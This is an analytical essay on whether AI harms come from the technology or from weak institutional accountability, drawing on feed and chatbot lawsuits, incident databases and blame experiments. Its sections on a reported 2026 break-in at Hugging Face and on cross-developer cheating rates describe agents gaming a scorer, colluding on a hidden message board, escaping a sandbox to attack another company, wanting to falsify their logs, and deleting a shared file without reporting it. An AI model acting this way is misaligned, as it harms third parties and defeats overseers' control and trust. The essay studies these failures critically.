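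The experiments may exaggerate the danger. Researchers trained each model on a single kind of bad example, while companies mix many kinds of data, and some critics argue that researchers should mix in harmless data too. Still, bad behaviour that spreads from one task to unrelated ones is a better candidate for a new kind of failure than fabrication is. If engineers train a spam filter on badly labelled emails, it only gets worse at sorting emails.

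A defender of the institutional claim can point out that companies choose their training data and can test a model before releasing it. Both precautions help, but before these experiments, a reviewer who found insecure code in the data would have expected the model to write insecure code and had little reason to test its views on enslaving humanity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

With agents, this kind of problem leads to bad actions instead of just bad answers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

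OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

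Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service, and turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing but gave the others useful information. About 700 later took part in the attack.

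METR inferred the agents' motives from their actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The agents soon found a way to calculate the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had got each string. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the strings they had calculated.

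In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful to all of them, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least a fifth of the agents in the sample also showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

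The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. When the agent issued a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested a simulation of the result. Most of its 17,600 actions failed.

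These findings have limits. Three people had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The investigators and OpenAI had also agreed not to cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### What OpenAI had chosen

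Reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, is older than LLMs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from a decade earlier that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. That program could do no harm outside its game, but the agents of 2026 could get out of their test and into another company's systems.

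OpenAI's training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, but OpenAI measured the increase only after the attack.

The company had also made choices about supervision. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It had switched off other safeguards to find out what the models could do before deciding how to protect the public. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its customers' models made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely.

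There had also been warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI. The agents' activity disabled the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally erasing the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents built a new board the next day.

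The leaders who dealt with the July outage lacked information that other people in the organisation had, and didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. Its public summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

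Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, reported that their models had escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

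The British institute is a government body with no product to sell, yet models misbehaved in its tests as well, so commercial pressure on testers can't be the whole explanation. Such pressure could still have shaped the models, since companies had trained them.

### Doubts among the staff

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training, required monitoring for its more capable models and set clearer rules about who can stop a test. In August it also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. The same month, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The two companies had similar problems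 but made different decisions, which shows how much choice they had.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and the sources said these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that safeguards would be enough to release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

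The reasons given in the sources are partly technical and partly institutional. Training by trial and error makes models better at gaming their rewards. The most advanced models sometimes leave their reasoning out of what they write, or write a misleading version of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some said their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

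OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's point about internal models, since most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

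Anonymous sources can't show how widespread these fears are, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. At least one researcher has spoken openly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, said there was no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, the technical problem and the institutional one make each other worse.

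### Unintended, unforeseen and unpreventable

Three excuses are easy to confuse in these cases: nobody intended the harm, nobody could foresee it, and nobody knew how to prevent it.

Nobody intended any of the failures described here, but this excuses very little. Although nobody at the Post Office set out to build software that reported false shortfalls, the organisation was responsible for what it did after the complaints began.

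Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Fabrication was predictable in general terms by November 2023, when Kalai and Santosh Vempala published *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an early version of the argument about birthdays. Emergent misalignment is the most likely to have been a real surprise. The attack on Hugging Face falls in between. OpenAI knew that models cheat, and had weeks of warnings that these ones were getting out of their test environment. But hundreds of agents working together to attack another company went beyond both, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. California, which is suing OpenAI over it, argues that it was foreseeable.

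Only the third excuse tests the institutional claim, because a company can't be blamed for failing to use a method that nobody has.

| Failure | What known methods could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Reward "I don't know" and check citations against real records | Stop all wrong answers without also losing some right ones |
| Emergent misalignment | Screen the training data and test the model on unrelated subjects | Reliably predict which data will cause it |
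| The attack on Hugging Face | Monitor the agents and stop the tests | Reliably train the tendency to cheat out of a model |

A fully accountable OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, which is a little generous because the company had studied the incident by then. But staff didn't need better software to stop the run on 27 June, or to keep the tests closed in July until they understood what the agents were doing. An outside authority that could demand an explanation for the June alarm might have made either decision more likely.

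The same authority couldn't have told OpenAI how to build a model that doesn't cheat. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still slip through as models and tasks become more complex. Not knowing how to make a model safe is a poor excuse for running it, and accountability could give the company a stronger reason to look for a solution and to keep a model switched off until it has one.

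This argument works only while a company can tell that something is wrong. OpenAI's staff could have read the plans for the July attack, because the agents wrote them down in plain language. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right, the newest models don't always write their plans down that way. A company could then run an unsafe model in good faith, and an inspector who asked for the evidence would see the same reassuring record as the company.

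## How much of the harm belongs to the technology and how much to the institution

OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat, and OpenAI let their tests continue after an alarm. The attack on Hugging Face probably needed both. Many of the harms described so far also have a technical cause and an institutional one. When the two causes make each other worse, there may be no correct percentage of the harm to assign to each.

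### Dividing ninety units of harm

Suppose a regulator could put a number on the harm that a product does in a year. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Strong accountability | Weak accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 10 | 20 |
| New technology | 25 | 100 |

Going from the old technology with strong accountability to the new technology with weak accountability adds 90 units of harm. If the technology changes first, harm rises from 10 to 25, so the new technology adds 15 units and weaker accountability adds the other 75. If accountability weakens first, harm rises from 10 to 20, so weaker accountability adds 10 units and the new technology adds the other 80. Technology's share of the added harm is therefore 17% or 89%, depending on which change is counted first.

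One way to settle this is to average the two orders, which assigns 47.5 units to technology and 42.5 to institutions. Economists call the result a Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method for dividing the gains from cooperation. It treats both causes alike, but it hides the fact that most of the harm arises only when both are present. The new technology alone would have added 15 units and weak accountability alone would have added 10. The other 65 require both, and the average gives half of them to each cause, although nothing about the product justifies an equal split.

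It is easier to say how much harm a particular change would prevent. Starting from 100 units of harm, returning to the old technology would prevent 80, and stronger accountability would prevent 75. These add up to 155, more than the 90 units that were added, because either change alone would prevent the same 65 units. People who blame the technology can truthfully say that 89% of the added harm would disappear without it, while those who blame the company can truthfully say that accountability would remove 83%.

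Epidemiologists face this problem when they divide a disease among its causes. Smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects, so reducing either one also lowers the risk attributable to the other, as *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* explains. Separate shares can add up to more than the combined share even when nobody has been exposed to both causes. In a worked example in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, the standard formula attributes 16.7% of a cancer to one exposure and 37.5% to another, a total of 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only 44.5%. With other numbers, the separate shares can total more than 100%.

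### Bricks, mortar and genes

The best-known argument against dividing up causes that interact comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who made it in 1974 during a dispute over how much of the variation in IQ scores was genetic. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of the original essay) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

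Lewontin thought people were confusing this problem with that of deciding which of two possible causes was at work. When a Post Office branch came up short, either somebody had taken the money or the Horizon software had made a mistake, and an investigator could try to find out which. Asking whether Horizon or the Post Office caused the wrongful convictions is more like asking about the bricks and mortar, because the software produced the false figures and the organisation used them to prosecute people.

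Scientists often try to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between cases instead. For example, they ask how much of the variation in people's heights is associated with differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which people the researchers study.

The invented figures show why. Suppose a researcher studies 100 weakly accountable companies, half of which use the new technology. Harm is 100 at the companies that use it and 20 at the others, so technology accounts for all the variation. A second researcher studies 100 companies that all use the technology, half of which are strongly accountable. Harm is 25 at the strongly accountable companies and 100 at the others, so accountability accounts for all the variation. Both researchers are right about their own sample. *Diversity and its causes*, an essay on Lewontin's work, raises the question of which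 mix of genes and environments should count as standard, and the same question arises here. If most large AI developers face similarly weak outside control, differences in harm between them will appear to come from the technology, no matter how much stronger control would have reduced that harm.

Changing one cause can greatly reduce a harm even when the other cause has a large share. Lewontin noted that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment does. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder of metabolism, but children who have it avoid most of its damage by following a special diet. Similarly, oversight might prevent most of a harm even if all the differences in harm between companies came from their technology.

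Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes that simply add together. Each then has the same effect regardless of the other, so dividing the total makes sense. This would be true in the table if the figure for the new technology with weak accountability were 35 instead of 100. Technology would then add 15 units and weak accountability 10, whichever was introduced first.

Assigning a percentage of the harm to the technology makes sense only if the technology does about as much harm whichever company runs it. The Grok episode showed that this isn't true of image generators. It may be closer to true of invented facts, which every developer's models produce, though at very different rates.

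Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The invented table has the same weakness. "Weak accountability" could mean that users have no appeal, that staff can't stop a release or that fines are too small to matter. A regulator who knew that accountability was worth 75 units would still not know which of these to fix.

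### When a technology favours one kind of institution

The table also assumes that either technology can go with either kind of institution. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave reasons to doubt this in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), where he argued that technical things can "embody specific forms of power and authority".

One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted to ruin the small growers. The machine suited one way of organising farming and benefited people who already farmed that way.

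Winner also made the stronger claim that a few technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. A state that owns an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever the state's politics. Most technologies are merely more compatible with some arrangements than with others. Later scholars have disputed his most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built on Long Island to keep out buses carrying poor and Black visitors. The argument about the harvester doesn't depend on that story, or on anyone's intentions.

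A company can refuse requests to a generative image model on its own servers, but not to one that people have downloaded. Releasing a model for download therefore changes what kinds of accountability are possible afterwards, because reforming the company later cannot recall the copies.

Part of what looks like an institutional cause may therefore be an effect of the technology. The reverse is also true, because institutions decide which technologies to develop. A university with close ties to large-scale farming built the harvester, and a company whose income depends on attention built the news feed. If each cause partly produces the other, even the modest claim that weak accountability alone adds 10 units is hard to defend, because the technology may be why accountability is weak.

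### Cheating rates across developers

Nobody has real figures for all four cells of the table, but some comparisons hold one factor roughly constant. The security company Gray Swan gives different developers' agents the same ordinary tasks and records how often the agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, reports results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

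| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models have the highest rate in the test and one of the lower ones, 54.8 percentage points apart, while its best model is only 7.2 points behind OpenAI's best. The same executives run both Google products, and the same courts and regulators can hold the company accountable for either, so neither which company made them nor its accountability to outsiders can explain the gap between them.

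Even so, the developer seems to matter, because the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's own models also differ, with Opus 5 cheating more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

How a company trained a particular model probably explains more of the harm than either "the technology" or "the institution". Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found in July that cheating on cybersecurity tests is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

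Training involves both the technology and the institution, because it is a technical process but managers decide how much time and money to spend on discouraging cheating. Google may have spent less on this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, or it may have found better methods by the time it trained Gemini 4. The published rates fit either explanation.

The rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which is too wide to distinguish it from several models with similar rates, though chance could not plausibly explain the gap between Google's two models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board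 in 2024. None of this shows that the results favour OpenAI, but it is a reason to want an independent assessment.

Tests by the British institute, AISI, also compare companies, but on older models and a different kind of task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1%. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because the detection software may miss some cheating. OpenAI did worse than Anthropic in these tests but better in Gray Swan's, so a ranking of companies depends heavily on which models and tasks the testers choose.

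### One company with two technologies

The opposite comparison keeps the company the same and changes the technology. Meta is a good subject because many of its internal documents have become public, first about feeds and then about chatbots.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were mistaken and conflicted with the company's policies, and admitted that Meta had enforced its rules on such conversations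 inconsistently.

This case resembles Facebook's feed mainly in how outsiders found out. Parents could not have learned from the product that Meta permitted such conversations, just as publishers could not have learned from the feed how many points an angry comment earned. In both cases, people inside the company could change the rule, and nobody outside could require them to explain it. The same kind of concealment occurred with two very different technologies, which supports the institutional claim.

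The decisions were less alike. Facebook's staff had to study the feed's results to discover that its formula rewarded anger. With the chatbots, someone wrote a rule that allowed them to flirt with children, and other people approved it. If anything, the institution's part is clearer in the chatbot case, since no one needed to study the results to see what was wrong with the rule.

Meta was careless, but it faced this decision only because of the technology. Its older product, the feed, can't hold a romantic conversation with a child, so Meta had never needed a rule about what its own software might say in one.

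This comparison can't separate accountability from other factors that stayed the same. Meta earns its money from attention in both businesses, so its business model could explain the resemblance just as well as a lack of outside control. Meta is also a convenient choice because it was already widely distrusted, and a fair test would include companies with good records on feeds. The document shows what Meta permitted, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations with children or what happened to those children.

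### What incident records count

Looking at more cases might seem to solve the problem of relying on one notorious company. Several organisations collect cases of AI harm, and people often cite these collections as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful.

The AI Incident Database is the best-known catalogue of AI incidents. Anyone can submit an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and editors group the news reports about it into a single entry. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, bases its yearly incident totals on these entries. It reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, and the 2026 edition reported a further rise. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that relies even more directly on the press, because it uses software to scan news from around the world for events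 that seem to involve AI.

These records can show that something has happened at least once and help researchers find similar cases, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because they include only what somebody noticed and reported. Press attention can also distort comparisons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old kind of system wrongly cuts off 1,000 people's benefits, and reporters cover 1% of the cases because the story is familiar. Chatbots give dangerous advice to 100 people, and reporters cover 20% of those cases because chatbots are newsworthy. The records would then contain 10 cases for the old system and 20 for chatbots, although the old system harmed ten times as many people.

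The bias can also change over time. Reports may rise because harm is rising, because more people use AI, or because editors have become interested in it. They may later fall because readers are bored. The Horizon scandal became famous years after the prosecutions, so a count of news stories would put much of that harm in the wrong decade. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so it may not appear in a record of AI incidents. A record that leaves out ordinary software can't show whether AI does more harm than the software it replaces.

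Totals also give very different events the same weight. An entry for a chatbot's bad answer to one person would add one to the total, and so would an entry for the 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok posted in nine days.

Some records collect reports from users instead of the press. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has published 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, which it describes as "not verified events". Most come from sites where programmers discuss their work. An LLM sorted the reports, and its most common label was overeagerness, at 43%. The LLM rated 79% of the reports as negligible or minor and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The collection is useful because press records would have missed most of the small failures. But programmers who post complaints online are an unusual group of users, and nobody knows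 how many tasks their agents completed without trouble. Gray Swan's cheating rates are more informative in that respect, because the company knows how many runs it made.

None of these records is designed to measure accountability. The AI Incident Database names the organisations that allegedly built and deployed a system, which helps identify who might be responsible. To test the institutional claim, a researcher would also need to know whether anyone could have made those organisations explain or change what they did.

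The AI Risk Repository, led by MIT researchers, comes closer to dividing causes because it sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them. Its first version, in August 2024, attributed 51% of 777 risks to AI and 34% to humans. The risks came from 43 earlier lists and frameworks, so the percentages reflect what experts have written, not what has happened. The categories also don't match the dispute over technology and institutions. If a company releases a model it knows is unsafe and the model then injures someone, the immediate cause is the AI system, but institutional critics object to the company's decision.

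People sometimes cite another official list as proof that generative AI creates new harms. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described twelve risks "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, including invented facts (which NIST calls confabulation), help with making weapons, threats to privacy, and obscene or abusive material. NIST did not specify which of the twelve are new and which are existing risks that generative AI makes worse. It had no need to, since it was writing for organisations that have to manage a risk whether it is new or not.

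### Whom people blame

Most people who hear about an AI incident decide who was at fault from a short account of what happened. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how British and American adults make this judgment. Participants read a story in which money disappeared from people's bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss and, separately, how much each was to blame.

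In the basic story, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system decided to do so by hacking banks. The 50 participants in the first experiment gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In the second experiment, participants who read that the user had told the AI to hack the banks gave the user an average of 87 and the AI 47. Having the AI choose the goal as well as the method made no significant difference to how much participants thought it had caused the loss.

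Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI less than a human for the same decision. When a human asked for money and an AI decided to hack the banks, the AI's blame rating was 74. When the roles were swapped, the human's rating was 94.

The ratings also show that people don't divide blame as if it were a fixed sum. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 82 for causing the loss and the AI 62, a total of 144. They thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they blamed the user far more. Blame evidently depends on intention and freedom to choose, not only on what would have prevented the harm. So even a perfect calculation of how much harm each cause adds would not settle who deserves the blame.

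The fourth experiment introduced the company that built the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In another, it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the company a major cause to about the same degree in both versions. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Some philosophers worry that people will stop holding anyone responsible once machines act independently, but these results suggest that the public would still hold the developer responsible.

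However, participants were told exactly what the developer had done wrong. Journalists often can't report this, because the evidence is inside the company. A report that leaves the developer out may make readers more likely to blame the user, as it did in the experiment. The experiment also used only stories about bank hacking, and people may judge a flattering chatbot or a wrongful ban differently.

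The fifth experiment shows that the way an AI is described can change how much people blame its user. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into an LLM that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but the user's average rating for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25. Real agents do consist of several components, often from different companies, so describing them that way is accurate, but it also gives people more things to blame. The experiment left out the developer, so nobody yet knows whether a company could reduce its own share of the blame by describing its product in parts.

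## Who answers in law, and what each diagnosis asks for

People who hear about an AI incident can blame the user, the developer and the machine at once, but a court has to decide who pays and who must change what they do. The dispute over causes therefore matters in practice. Existing law on negligence, defective products and misleading customers should be enough, once somebody enforces it, if unaccountable institutions cause the harm, but lawmakers need to write rules for the technology if the technology causes it.

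Neither conclusion strictly follows. Existing law can apply to new technology, and a rule for one kind of software may be the only practical way to hold its owner accountable. But injured people and state governments have now used existing law against both social media feeds and chatbots, so there is some evidence of how far it applies.

### Suing over the design of a feed

For decades, American courts rarely let claims against social media companies reach trial. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is generally not liable for what its users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but not the site. Courts read this immunity broadly, and it also leaves Americans little recourse when a platform removes their posts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies'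 accountability* points out that the United States, the companies' home country, became a uniquely difficult place to sue them.

Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over how companies had built their products. The first such case to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to count her likes, and that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and called the apps a "digital casino". According to a Meta memo they showed the jury, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although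 Instagram's minimum age was 13.

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, replied that K.G.M. had suffered abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. But the jury only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, which it could be even if there were other causes. Jurors therefore didn't have to work out each cause's share, which is impossible when causes interact.

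On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent in their design and in failing to warn users. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta. That percentage divides the damages between the companies and does not measure how much of her illness either caused. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July.

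A verdict about one person is poor evidence about teenagers in general, but it complements the experiments on feeds, which could easily miss a rare, serious injury. Jurors spent five weeks examining one girl's life, though they could not see how she would have fared without Instagram.

### An Instagram full of drying paint

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. She later wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm, regardless of what K.G.M. had looked at.

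Mike Masnick rejects this distinction. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram that still has infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he says. He argues that the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, so a lawsuit over the features is really a lawsuit over the posts. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, likewise calls the distinction "illusory", because choosing how to present other people's posts is an editorial decision.

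Masnick's example proves that the posts are necessary for the harm, but not that the design is harmless. A carmaker is responsible for bad brakes even though the car can't injure anyone while its tank is empty.

His legal worry is harder to dismiss. Every website chooses an order for its posts, even if it's just newest first. If any such choice can count as a defective design, Section 230 protects very little. A small forum also has far less money than Meta to defend itself.

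The line is also clearer for some features than for others. Autoplay works the same way whatever the video. But the weight Facebook put on comments in 2018 caused harm by selecting angry posts, so anyone who sued over it would be complaining about which posts they saw. The reasoning that won K.G.M.'s case may therefore not apply to the best-documented harm from feeds.

### What the states won from Meta

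States have also avoided Section 230 by suing over deception, since its immunity covers what users post, not what a company tells the public about its own product. New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, the jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law thousands of times and imposed $375 million in penalties.

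In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and imposed mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal. One order under general law can apparently cover both a feed and a chatbot.

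Four more states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. They were the first of 29 to try their consumer protection claims, and all 29 also accused the company of illegally collecting children's data. As Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, the states built their case on design and deception because Meta could use Section 230 to defend itself against claims about content. Meta said it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible.

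The trial lasted eight days. On 26 August, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Some of the deal's terms depend on what Meta's rivals do.

| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s, unless a parent lifts it | Two hours | One hour |
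| Overnight block for under-18s, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

The second column addresses a problem that holding one company accountable can't solve. A platform that limits teenagers' use at night may lose them to another platform. Meta published an open letter the same day urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

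Meta must also hide like counts from under-18s and offer them a feed without personalised ranking. Infinite scroll stays, although K.G.M.'s lawyers had made it central to their case. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

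In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta has had to pay and change its products, but it will therefore explain itself to officials and not to parents.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The guaranteed payments in its settlement with the states average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of that revenue. The restrictions on teenagers' use may cost the company more, because it makes money from their attention.

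Other companies have since settled. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. Two teenagers were due to have their claims heard together in Los Angeles in November, but TikTok and YouTube settled with them weeks beforehand, Meta at the end of October, and Snap on the morning of 2 November. The terms of the settlements with the teenagers are secret.

The judges had chosen such trials as test cases to help the parties in thousands of similar lawsuits estimate their chances. Goldman told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that when test cases settle, "we still don't get the data that we need". Settlements also set no precedent. The companies are paying, but courts have said little about which design choices were unlawful, so an engineer building the next app has only one contested verdict as a guide.

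Even so, the states got all this under existing law. Congress passed no new statute on addictive design, and Zweifel-Keegan says in an opinion piece in *A view from DC* that the Meta settlement brought in a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. But this method is slow; K.G.M. first opened YouTube about 14 years before her verdict.

### When the company's own model writes the words

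Section 230 protects a company from liability for information someone else provided. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, no other user wrote it, so the company has a weaker claim to immunity.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this point in February 2023, when the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. He said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content, and he assumed that Section 230 would not protect such output. The court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, so the question remained unsettled.

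Farrell and his co-authors describe a language model as a summary of other people's writing, which supports the idea that chatbots continue an old tradition. AI companies could use the same description to reply that they merely pass on what others have said. But Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and whoever writes a summary is at least partly responsible for it. The more a chatbot resembles an author, the easier its maker is to sue under ordinary law, so in this respect the technology's novelty reduces the need for new rules.

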